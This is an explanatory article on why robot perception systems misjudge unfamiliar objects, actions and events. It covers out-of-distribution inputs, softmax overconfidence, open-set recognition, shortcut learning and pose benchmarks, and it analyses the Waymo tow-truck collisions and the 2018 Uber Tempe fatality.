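# How Pattern-Matching Robots Fail on Unfamiliar Objects, Actions and Events

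## What pattern matching is and what falls outside it

Robots that work outside a fenced factory cell have to recognize what is around them, and most do it by pattern matching, which means assigning an input to a category or a movement based on its similarity to stored or learned examples. This works as long as the robot's surroundings resemble the examples, but a robot that meets something unfamiliar can misjudge it and move its wheels or arm wrongly as a result.

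On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out of the center turn lane into the lane beside it. A driverless car from the ride-hailing company Waymo came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator, its software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a persistent mismatch in orientation between the tow truck and the pickup, which was an unusual arrangement of two common vehicles.

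### From sensing to movement

Several steps lie between a robot's camera image and a collision. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, describes them as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the same work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Errors are easier to follow if the work is divided into five steps. Sensors deliver raw data. Recognition turns the data into objects with labels and positions. Prediction estimates where those objects will go next, usually from a record of where they have been, called their tracking history. Planning chooses a path, and low-level controllers turn the path into motor commands.

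The steps run at different speeds. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a quadrotor drone detects objects in about 30 camera frames a second, updates its 3D map about twice a second, and replans its path about ten times a second, while its flight controller makes about 200 corrections a second to follow that path. Each part uses the latest output from its neighbors, so one bad plan can steer some twenty motor corrections before the next plan replaces it. The controller compensates for disturbances such as wind, but it can't correct a path that the planner drew around the wrong object. The high frame rate helps with stray errors, because the next frame arrives a thirtieth of a second later and may correct them. An error that persists from frame to frame is more dangerous, as the odd angle did in Phoenix.

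### Three ways to match a pattern

One of the earliest designs stores a picture. In the example in Robohub's *how template matching works in robot vision*, an engineer puts a circuit board under the camera, drags a box around it on a screen and saves the crop, and the robot then searches later images for it. The simplest search, as Vision Systems Design's *Applying pattern matching software in machine vision applications* explains, steps the template across the image and compares the two pixel by pixel. One common score is the sum of absolute differences:

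SAD(u, v) = Σ |I(u + i, v + j) − T(i, j)|

Here I is the brightness of the image, T is the brightness of the template, and the sum runs over all template pixels (i, j). The position (u, v) with the lowest score is the best match. Turning the board or bringing the camera closer makes the score worse, even though the board is the same, so more advanced matchers also search across sizes and rotations. Engineers still use related methods to find one specific tool or cup, because these methods need few example images and, as Gammelli and colleagues point out, engineers can inspect the matches when something goes wrong. Everything except the board falls outside the template, so the system has no representation of a coffee cup that somebody left on the conveyor.

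A trained classifier replaces the picture with a function f that maps any image to a label. Engineers fit f to pairs (x, y) of an image and its correct label. Training determines which features count towards a category, and those features are the category's signature. Engineers don't specify the signature themselves, and it can include features they didn't intend. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, imagine a household robot arm that identifies objects partly by their background. Cooking items usually appear in kitchens, so the robot may fail to recognise a pan on a sofa. An ordinary classifier is also closed-set, meaning that it must return one label from a fixed list whatever the camera shows, and it often returns a wrong one with high confidence.

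Some newer robots act without first assigning a label to what they see. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, write the policy of such a robot as π(a | h, c): the probability of the next stretch of movements a, given the history h of observations and actions so far and a task c, such as an instruction to fold a towel. In imitation learning, engineers adjust the network until it assigns high probability to the movements that experts demonstrated. Calling this pattern matching stretches the term a little, since the network does not search stored examples, but its output still depends on how far a scene resembles the demonstrations in the respects that training made important. Mehta and colleagues list unfamiliar conditions among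 the field's open problems. Without a label to check, an observer also cannot easily tell whether the robot misread the object or read it correctly and moved badly.

### What makes an input out-of-distribution

P_train is the probability distribution that produced the training examples, and P_test is the one the robot meets in use. Standard training methods assume that the two are equal. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses the term out-of-distribution (OOD) when P_train and P_test differ as joint distributions of inputs and labels.

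That definition works better for a population of inputs than for a single odd object in front of a robot. Sinha and colleagues therefore add a second idea, functional uncertainty, which concerns when a particular trained function's individual outputs are reliable. The function can fail on a rare input even where P_test equals P_train, because the finite training set held too few examples like it. For a single input, then, OOD means unlike the training examples in ways that can make the output unreliable. Sinha and colleagues concede that researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition.

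It matters a good deal whether a known thing looks different or a new kind of thing has turned up. Researchers call a changed appearance covariate shift: the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y | x), the rule that connects an input to its right label, stays put. A drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then flies at night is an example, since a tree after dark is still a tree. For a new kind of thing the term is semantic shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as the appearance of classes that were absent from training. In the dark, the right label is still on the classifier's list and a better function might find it. Faced with a new kind of thing, a closed-set classifier will be wrong whichever label it returns. (The vocabulary is not settled. Hodge and colleagues use "label shift" for the arrival of a new class, whereas Sinha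 and colleagues use it for a change in how often the known classes occur, as when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians.)

Training data set one boundary and the designers set another. An automated vehicle has an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market:

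- A Chinese sign lies outside the design domain.
- A rare European sign, present in only a handful of training images, lies inside the domain but outside what the model learned.
- The model may also fail to learn a sign because of the settings that engineers chose for training.

Hodge and colleagues count all of these as out-of-distribution (OOD) with respect to either the design or the model. Including the last case applies the term loosely, since the fault comes from how the engineers trained the model, not from anything new on the road.

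### Objects, actions, events and combinations

The most systematic attempt to sort novelties came from SAIL-ON, a program on AI in open-ended environments run by the US defense research agency DARPA. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that SAIL-ON defined novelty as a situation that violates the explicit or implicit assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) lists the program's eight levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. The paper notes that some novelties fit more than one level, but four headings are enough to cover most robot failures.

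The simplest case is an unfamiliar object, such as a type of obstacle that appears in none of a warehouse robot's training data. An unknown action is behavior that fits none of the patterns the system can recognize or predict. For example, a warehouse worker might crawl along an aisle after a dropped scanner when the robot's prediction software covers only people who walk or stand. The worker is a familiar object, but the crawling is an unknown action. Only things with a will of their own can act in this sense. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023), for instance, excludes a change in a pendulum's swing.

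A novel event is a situation or sequence of happenings that neither the designers nor the training covered, even if every object in it is familiar. For example, a kitchen pipe bursts and water spreads across the floor in front of a household robot. SAIL-ON defines events more narrowly, leaving out whatever an agent directly brings about by choice, but on a road or in a home a person's choice often starts the sequence. The last category is new combinations of familiar parts, such as the pan on the sofa or the pickup in Phoenix, which is close to what SAIL-ON calls relations. Testers can easily overlook these combinations because a checklist of objects would show every item as covered.

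A robot can meet unfamiliar conditions from the start of a task or partway through it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms that learn their movements, includes 22 changes to a task's conditions, such as different objects or camera settings, and 20 that occur during the task, such as an object that moves or a camera that fails. Only the second group tests whether a robot can recover in the middle of a movement. Some of the changes affect the robot rather than its surroundings. A badly calibrated arm or a delayed camera feed can give the software unfamiliar input even in an ordinary kitchen.

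Adversarial inputs differ from merely unfamiliar ones because an attacker designs them to deceive the system by exploiting its signatures.

### Novel to whom, and for what

Chadwick and colleagues point out that something is novel only in comparison with some experience, record or model. Novelty also depends on the robot's job. Hodge and colleagues observe that a cleaning robot and a delivery robot in the same hospital encounter different distributions of inputs. A spill that is routine for the cleaning robot may therefore be new to the delivery robot.

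Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, build this dependence into the mathematics. They measure how dissimilar a state of the world is from past experience, with a measure that depends on the task, and treat differences below a threshold δ as no difference at all. They take the measurement twice, once in the world and once in what the sensors deliver, so a change can be real and still invisible to the robot. Harm is a separate quantity, which they call regret:

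R = ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, a*)

This is the loss ℓ from the action a that the robot took in world state w, minus the loss from the best action a*.

An input can be novel without impairing an agent's performance. Boult and colleagues tested the framework on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The further they moved the strength of the push from the value the agent assumed, the worse its predictions became. Yet reasonable changes to the push, or to gravity, did not impair an optimal agent that could not adapt. It struggled at the extremes, when a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately tipped the pole past its limit. CartPole is a toy problem, and a car in traffic has far less room for error, but the result is enough to show that a novel input does not prove that novelty caused a failure.

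### Judging the whole robot

Sinha and colleagues conclude from the same separation that roboticists should ask how competent the whole robot remains when it uses a model in a loop, over time, on unfamiliar data. Machine-learning researchers usually measure how much accuracy the model itself loses. In their example, a delivery drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed will probably be unaffected, but it may crash if it misses a nearby tree. Each error can count as one missed detection in an accuracy score.

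A sporadic miss may be tolerable, but a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images gets degraded output for the entire trip. At high speed, even one missed frame can make a collision unavoidable. Other parts of the robot can limit the damage: readings from a second sensor can contradict the camera's, or the planner can avoid aggressive maneuvers where data is sparse.

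This is a position paper, and its drone and household arm are thought experiments, so it does not measure how often the rest of a robot compensates for a recognition error. Judging a whole robot is also harder than testing a component, because the result depends on speed, surroundings and fallback behavior. Sinha and colleagues describe certifying such combinations in complex systems as broadly understudied. Still, explaining an actual accident seems to require judging the whole robot, because the behavior of the entire car led to the collision with the pickup.

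Four questions follow for any case:

1. Did the input lie outside what engineers had trained or designed the system for?
2. Did recognition fail, or did a later stage?
3. Did the system detect that something was wrong?
4. What did it do then?

For Phoenix, the second question has the clearest answer, because Waymo located the defect in prediction. Both cars made contact, but Waymo did not report in its filing whether either system registered anything unusual beforehand. A later recall shows why the first question cannot be skipped. In June 2024 Waymo recalled 672 of its automated driving systems because they "could fail to avoid a pole or similar object" (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration [NHTSA], 2024). Poles are among the most familiar objects on a street. If the object had been a fallen statue, most people would have blamed the failure on its strangeness without looking further.

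The first question is the one outsiders can least often settle. Companies rarely publish their training data, and a recall filing does not require them to. Waymo called the towing arrangement exceptionally rare, which describes how often it occurs on the road, not whether the training set included anything like it. The filing lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for not reported. The angled pickup was probably outside what the software had learned, but the public record does not confirm this.

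## Why recognizers give confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

Researchers in a laboratory, unlike outsiders looking at the Phoenix collisions, know which labels a recognizer has learned, so they can test it on something they left out. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) compares several object detectors, which are programs that draw a box around each object in an image and label it. Earlier detectors that had never learned the label "giraffe" called a giraffe a cow, a sheep, a dog or a horse, and they called a bed a sofa. For a closed-set recognizer that hasn't learned "giraffe", the name of a similar animal is about the best answer available, but that doesn't explain why such answers often come with high confidence.

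### How scores become percentages

For each image, a classifier computes one score per label. The scores, written z, have no fixed scale, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here p_k is the probability of label k, e is about 2.718, and the sum runs over every label on the list. Suppose a warehouse robot's classifier has the labels box, pallet and person, and gives an image scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so "box" gets 54.6/58.3, or about 94%. If every score doubles, to 8, 2 and 0, "box" gets 99.7%, even though that label is no more likely to be right.

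The percentages depend only on the differences between the scores, not on their overall level. Subtracting 10 from each original score leaves −6, −9 and −10, and "box" still gets 94%. An image that closely resembles a box can therefore get the same percentage as one that hardly resembles anything on the list. The percentages compare the known labels with one another and do not measure whether any of them fits.

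*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) notes that softmax is the correct way to turn scores into probability estimates under the usual training method. But those estimates assume that the right label is on the list. If the robot's camera is pointing at a ladder, the correct probability for each of the three labels is zero, and softmax can't output that because its percentages have to add up to 100.

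### Confidence far from the training data

One might expect the scores to even out on strange inputs, so that every label ends up with a similar percentage. Hein and colleagues proved that the opposite happens in a very common type of network. A ReLU network consists mostly of weighted sums and a simple operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof runs roughly as follows:

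1. These operations divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within one region the scores follow f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a matrix with one row per label and a is a list of constants.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Since there are only finitely many regions and each is convex, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. From then on, each label's score changes at a constant rate. The label with the fastest-growing score pulls ahead, its lead widens as α grows, and its softmax percentage approaches 100.

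This is the doubling from the warehouse example, repeated without end.

The theorem requires that no region give two labels identical rows in V, since those labels could then stay tied however large the input grows. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, and it is hard to imagine an ordinary trained network violating it. The result holds for almost every starting input, and the chance of picking an exception at random is zero. For robots, the most important condition is that inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge.

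The researchers therefore also experimented on a network trained to sort small photographs into the ten categories of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They fed it random noise and scaled the noise up until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of about 8. They then forced the scaled noise back into the valid brightness range, and the network's confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the resulting images.

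More ordinary inputs gave less extreme results. The network's average top confidence was 95% on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 74% on photographs of classrooms. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images but stayed far above 10%, which is what an even split among the ten labels would have given. Average top confidence was 83% on unscaled noise, higher than on the classrooms.

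This behavior depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues also analyzed radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on an input's distance from stored training examples. All the scores shrink towards zero when an input is far from every example, so the percentages provably become nearly equal. Matching by similarity therefore doesn't have to produce confident errors far from the data, but the networks that made modern image recognition successful lack this guarantee.

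### Open space

Walter Scheirer and colleagues had already described the underlying problem geometrically in 2013, when they introduced open-set recognition, which can also answer "none of the known categories". Each input is a point in a space whose axes are the measured features. Training examples fill small parts of this space, and the rest is open space. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) defines open space more exactly as everything outside the balls of radius r centered on the training examples.

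Open space risk is the share of a label's territory that lies in the open:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The function f(x) is 1 where the recognizer assigns the label and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a larger region that contains both O and the training examples. For example, a crude recognizer might label anything taller than 8 cm a mug, including a floor lamp, and measure heights up to 108 cm. Its mug label would cover a 100 cm range. If the mugs in its training set were 8 to 12 cm tall, 96 cm of that range would lie beyond every example, so the open space risk would be 0.96.

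Engineers could end the mug label at 13 cm, which would lower the risk to 1/5. Ending it at 11 cm would lower the risk to zero, but the recognizer would then reject some of the mugs it learned from. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between open space risk, R_O, and training error, R_ε. Scheirer and colleagues proposed minimizing R_O + λR_ε, where λ sets how much the training error counts.

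Their own first method, the 1-vs-set machine, gave a label only to inputs between two parallel planes, whereas an ordinary linear classifier gives it to everything on one side of a single plane. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) points out that the space between the planes is still infinite, so some open space risk remains. Open space risk is also a limited measure because it counts volume, so a region of feature space that no real object would occupy counts as much as an equally large one full of strollers and wheelchairs.

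One remedy is to add a label called "other" and train it on miscellaneous objects, which helps with objects like those. But *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) counts the miscellaneous examples as known data too, so there is still open space beyond them. If engineers train "other" on trees, mailboxes and trash cans, the label acquires its own signature, and a ladder may match "pallet" better than it matches "other".

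Hein and colleagues tried a closely related method, training the CIFAR-10 network to spread its confidence evenly over all ten labels whenever it received random noise. Its confidence on noise dropped from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten labels. On house numbers it dropped from 80% to 33%, so the training carried over to some images that the researchers hadn't used. It barely changed on CIFAR-100, from 76.4% to 76.1%. Of the three kinds of input, the CIFAR-100 photographs look most like the familiar ones, though they show other categories. They are probably also the most relevant to a robot, which will meet a type of vehicle that isn't among its labels far more often than random noise.

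### Incidental cues

Besides struggling with inputs far from its training data, a network may rely on the wrong features. Suppose that nearly every forklift in a warehouse robot's training images stands on yellow floor markings. The markings then predict the label "forklift" about as well as the forklift does, and training can produce a network that depends on them. The usual test won't reveal this, because test images tend to come from the same warehouses and show the same markings. In another building, the network may mislabel a forklift on bare concrete or label a pallet on yellow lines as a forklift.

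Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this shortcut learning and argue that many known failures of deep learning are symptoms of it. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, find traces of it in failures under changed conditions, vulnerability to adversarial inputs and bias towards majority groups. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) explains that when an easy feature is enough to classify the training images correctly, networks tend to learn it instead of the features that make up the object. The household arm that fails to recognize a pan on a sofa would be an example. Geirhos and colleagues add that psychologists and educators know related problems, so the tendency may be common to learning systems in general, including biological ones. Their paper is a perspective piece, and "shortcut" is broad enough to fit a great many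 failures after the fact, so the idea is more useful when it is used to predict which change will cause an error.

One such prediction follows from how people take photographs. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, observes that few people would crouch behind a television to take its picture. Image collections therefore show mostly the fronts of things, at a comfortable distance, whereas a robot vacuum sees the backs of televisions every day. *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) found that distance matters too. An operator moved objects towards and away from the camera of iCub, a humanoid research robot, and a network trained on standard photographs failed when the objects were far away and looked small.

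### Familiar objects in strange poses and places

Two well-known tests from 2018 and 2019 measured these effects on a larger scale. Both used networks trained on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks are now old, so the results are of historical interest, but the test designs are still instructive.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet categories that matter in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. They first checked that Google's Inception-v3 classifier could recognize computer-generated images of the objects. From common viewpoints it labeled 83% of the images correctly, slightly better than its 77% on real ImageNet photographs. When the researchers then rotated and moved each object at random, the median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3.09%. Turning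 an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could change a correct label into a wrong one. The classifier labeled one oddly posed fire truck a fireboat with 98% confidence.

The 3% figure partly reflects random placement, which put many objects so far from the virtual camera that they looked tiny. The correct answers came mostly from nearby objects, and a car rarely has to recognize something like a distant upside-down bus. The median confidence was 0.21 for wrong labels and 0.41 for right ones, so a low score often accompanied an error. But errors with a confidence of at least 0.7 occurred across the whole range of poses and involved 797 different wrong labels. Adding misclassified poses of the 30 objects to the training data did not help much with other objects of the same categories, which suggests that the network learned those particular objects rather than a general rule about rotation.

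*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested recognizers on real photographs. The researchers paid people to photograph household objects at home, and randomly assigned each photo one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations and one of three viewpoints. The test set has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, six networks from 2012 to 2018 all performed 40–45% worse than on ImageNet. One of them, ResNet-152, got 29% right. In a preliminary check, seven people scored around 95%.

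The researchers had recorded the rotation, background and viewpoint in each photograph, so they could also trace the drop in accuracy to its causes. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 20% between the best and worst rotations and by about 15% between the best and worst backgrounds, with a similar gap for viewpoints. Most of the lost accuracy returned when the researchers kept only the photographs with favorable settings.

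A critic objected to the test in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020). The networks were designed to label a single object, but Barbu and colleagues ran them on uncropped scenes, some with several objects, so clutter could explain some of the drop in accuracy. This seems a fair criticism of the overall drop, but it applies less to the comparison between rotations, since all of those photographs came from the same homes and the same procedure.

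### What larger models have changed

Since then, engineers have trained much larger models on much more data. These include vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. One obvious reply to the older results is that broad training makes fewer inputs unfamiliar. For example, a model that has seen buses from every side would not find a bus unfamiliar from any angle.

The best support for this reply comes from *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024). The study tested people and models on 147 images of 51 kinds of object, some upright and some rotated. Each image came with two labels to choose from, so guessing would score 50%.

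| Tested on two-choice questions | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Five image-only networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |

Nearly half of the rotated images were chosen because another network had mislabeled them, which makes the test harder for networks than a random selection would be. On the remaining rotated images, people were still almost perfect and the best image-only network scored 82%.

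Gemini 1.5 Flash practically matched people, so a model can overcome this weakness. The image-only network that did best on the rotated images had trained on 3.6 billion images, but its accuracy still fell from 100% to 70%, and Ollikka and colleagues conclude that scaling alone seems insufficient. Outsiders can't tell whether Gemini did better because its training data included more rotated objects or for some other reason. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors may well do better.

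The networks seemed to make these errors because they relied on details. All five image-only networks labeled a rotated stretcher a matchstick, and Ollikka and colleagues speculate that its thin legs were the reason. Most people recognized the stretcher after seeing the image for only 40 milliseconds, apparently from its overall shape. But across all rotated objects, such short exposure lowered people's accuracy to about 70%, close to the networks' average. People seem to need extra time to process an unusual view, whereas these networks do a fixed amount of computation per image.

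*Ultimate3D* (2026) reports that the image collections used to teach vision-language models to follow instructions still consist mostly of standard views. Additional training on computer-generated images from varied directions raised the scores of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a fairly small model, by an average of 60 percentage points on questions about an object's orientation, the camera's viewpoint and the type of shot. Part of that gain came from the model no longer refusing to answer, and none of the questions asked what the object was. The result still suggests that missing views in the training data cause errors that engineers can fix, at least when they know which views are missing.

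Objects that contradict common sense remain difficult for some models. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models on questions about counterintuitive objects. Two open models answered 19% and 32% of them correctly, and a closed commercial model answered 43% correctly. The paper attributes the errors to objects that depart from the usual combinations in the training data. Those combinations seem much like the incidental cues above. The two open models, LLaVA-NeXT-8B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, are small and older, so the strongest models of 2026 would probably score higher.

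A recognizer trained on a larger dataset still has to choose from a fixed list of names. Many vision-language recognizers compare an image with names that engineers supply. The network converts the image and each name into a vector, a long sequence of numbers, and returns the name whose vector is most similar to the image's. Even if its training data included thousands of ladders, it can't return "ladder" unless that name is on the list.

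Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested six such classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran each photograph twice, once with the full list of names and once without the correct name, so every answer in the second run was wrong. They then looked for a confidence threshold that would separate right answers from wrong ones. A threshold that kept 95% of the right answers let through so many wrong ones that only 46–58% of the accepted answers were correct. That percentage would be higher for most robots, because they would meet unlisted objects less often than in half of all images. The share of wrong answers that pass the threshold does not depend on how often unlisted objects appear, and by the published counts it was between 53% and 69%.

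Misclassifications increased when Miller and colleagues lengthened the lists of names, because each added name is another possible wrong match. So although a list with every possible name would solve the problem in theory, engineers have to choose between a short list that leaves things out and a long one that causes more confusion among the things it includes.

Models that answer in free text don't need a list of labels, but they can still name the wrong thing. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes confident and entirely wrong answers about rare species and specialized medical images. The paper's remedy is to train models to answer "I don't know" instead. This has the same difficulty as the "other" label, since a model has to extend its refusals to things that no refusal example covered.

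*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that engineers train an object detector to find the listed objects and ignore everything else. The detector may therefore give an unfamiliar object a known label or output nothing for it. Researchers have built detectors with an explicit "unknown" label to address both problems, but even these fail to flag more than half of the unlisted objects. On one demanding benchmark in *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), the best unknown recall, which is the share of unlisted objects that a detector finds and labels unknown, is 39.2%. In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) report between 29.8% and 43.5% across three benchmarks, ahead of every earlier detector they compared.

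Zhang and colleagues also traced the stage at which the detector lost unlisted objects. In one benchmark, their starting detector drew a good box around 61% of these objects and labeled them unknown. It then discarded them because its final output keeps only a limited number of the highest-scoring boxes, and patches of background scored higher. Adding a second score for how well a box fits an object of any kind recovered many of them.

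These benchmarks are a hard test for the idea that broad training makes inputs familiar. The unlisted objects are everyday things that may well have appeared in the training images without labels. If a zebra is unlabeled in a training photograph, the detector learns to treat it as background, so more photographs like that would make zebras more familiar without making them easier to detect. The robot's planner then receives a list of objects that omits the zebra, and plans a path as if the zebra's space were empty.

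## How misread objects lead to wrong movements

Besides missing an object entirely, a robot can detect it in time but label it wrongly, and then expect it to move in a way that it doesn't. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo SUV to which the ride-hailing company Uber had added its own automated driving system. An operator at the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency.

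The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recorded data. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software labeled Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

### From first detection to impact

The car was traveling at about 44 mph in the right-hand of two lanes when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 350 feet (107 meters) ahead. She was walking to the right but was still to the left of both lanes, where two turn lanes begin to form. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and no sensor reported a fault. The software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or, if it could not identify the object, "other".

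| Seconds before impact | Label | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet | None |
| 5.2 | Other | None | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Discarded | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Restarted | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Discarded at every switch | Switches between staying put and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Discarded | Stays where it is |
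| 2.5 | Bicycle | Restarted | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Discarded | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Discarded | Along the car's lane |

The system tracked Herzberg until the crash but never labeled her a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths it predicted for her touched the car's path.

### How a label became a path

To predict an object's movement, Uber's software first gave it a goal based on its label and location. For example, an object labeled "vehicle" in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history to generate several possible paths, which it updated as new positions came in.

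Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and predicted Herzberg's path as if she had just appeared. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, since by 3.9 seconds before impact she had walked from the turn lanes into the left lane. But the label changed several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, and each time the software started a new history.

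The lost history probably isn't the whole explanation. The software labeled her a "bicycle" for about a second, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which was long enough to collect a new series of positions. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, although she was walking across it. The goal assigned with the label seems to have outweighed her observed movement. This is an inference from the timeline, and the NTSB cautions that prediction depended on many more factors than its table lists.

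Even the alarm at 1.2 seconds came from a wrong prediction. Herzberg had reached the car's lane by then, and the software applied its usual assumption that a bicycle will ride along its current lane. It therefore correctly expected a collision but was still wrong about which way she was going.

The label "other" worked differently. The NTSB explains that the software gave an object with this label no goal, because its direction was unknown. The software treated the object's current position as fixed, and counted the object as a possible obstacle only if that position was directly in the car's path. It therefore handled an unknown direction as if it meant no movement. That assumption is right for many unidentified things on a road, such as a strip of tire, but not for all of them.

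The consequences were worst 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software classified Herzberg as an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking to the right, into the planned path. Three tenths of a second later, the maneuver was no longer possible.

A closed-set classifier must assign every object to one of its known classes, but Uber's software could also label an object "unknown." That option did little to protect Herzberg, because the later steps did not treat "unknown" objects cautiously enough for the situation.

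### One second without braking

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require braking of more than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) of more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. The operator could take over during that second but received no alert that it had begun.

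Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would make extreme maneuvers to avoid a hazard that did not exist. This worry was reasonable for an experimental system, since unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. But the design also limited how the car could respond after the one-second delay. If braking within set limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake up to those limits. If not, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

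In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, but only because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next intersection. The NTSB concluded that programming the car not to brake when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads riskier.

### How much time there was to stop

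The following calculation estimates how late the car could have started to brake and still stopped within Uber's limits. It uses the limits and the speed from the NTSB's report, but the NTSB did not publish such an estimate.

1. A speed of 44 mph is 19.7 m/s. Braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ reaches 7 m/s² after 7/5 = 1.4 seconds.
2. In those 1.4 seconds the car travels 19.7 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 ≈ 25.3 meters. It slows by (5 × 1.4²)/2 = 4.9 m/s, to 14.8 m/s.
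3. At a steady 7 m/s² it needs another 14.8²/(2 × 7) ≈ 15.6 meters to stop.

The total is about 41 meters, a distance that a car covers in roughly 2.1 seconds at 44 mph. (The NTSB's report also contains a figure of 2.1 seconds, but it is the time the car would take to come to a halt under much harder braking, at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity.)

When the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, the car still had about half a second to spare. A stop at that point would have stayed within the limits, so the software would not have classed it as an emergency or suppressed the braking. The car didn't brake then because the software had not predicted that Herzberg would keep walking.

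Half a second is a small margin, and the calculation assumes that the software decides and the brakes respond immediately. But the car did not have to stop completely. Slowing down would have given her more time to get out of the lane.

The same arithmetic suggests that the second in which the system suppressed braking mattered less than its earlier predictions. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 meters left. If it had begun to brake then, within its braking limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because the braking force would have been building up over nearly all of that distance. The lower speed might have made her injuries less severe, but to stop normally the car would have had to begin braking about a second earlier.

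### Pedestrians away from crosswalks

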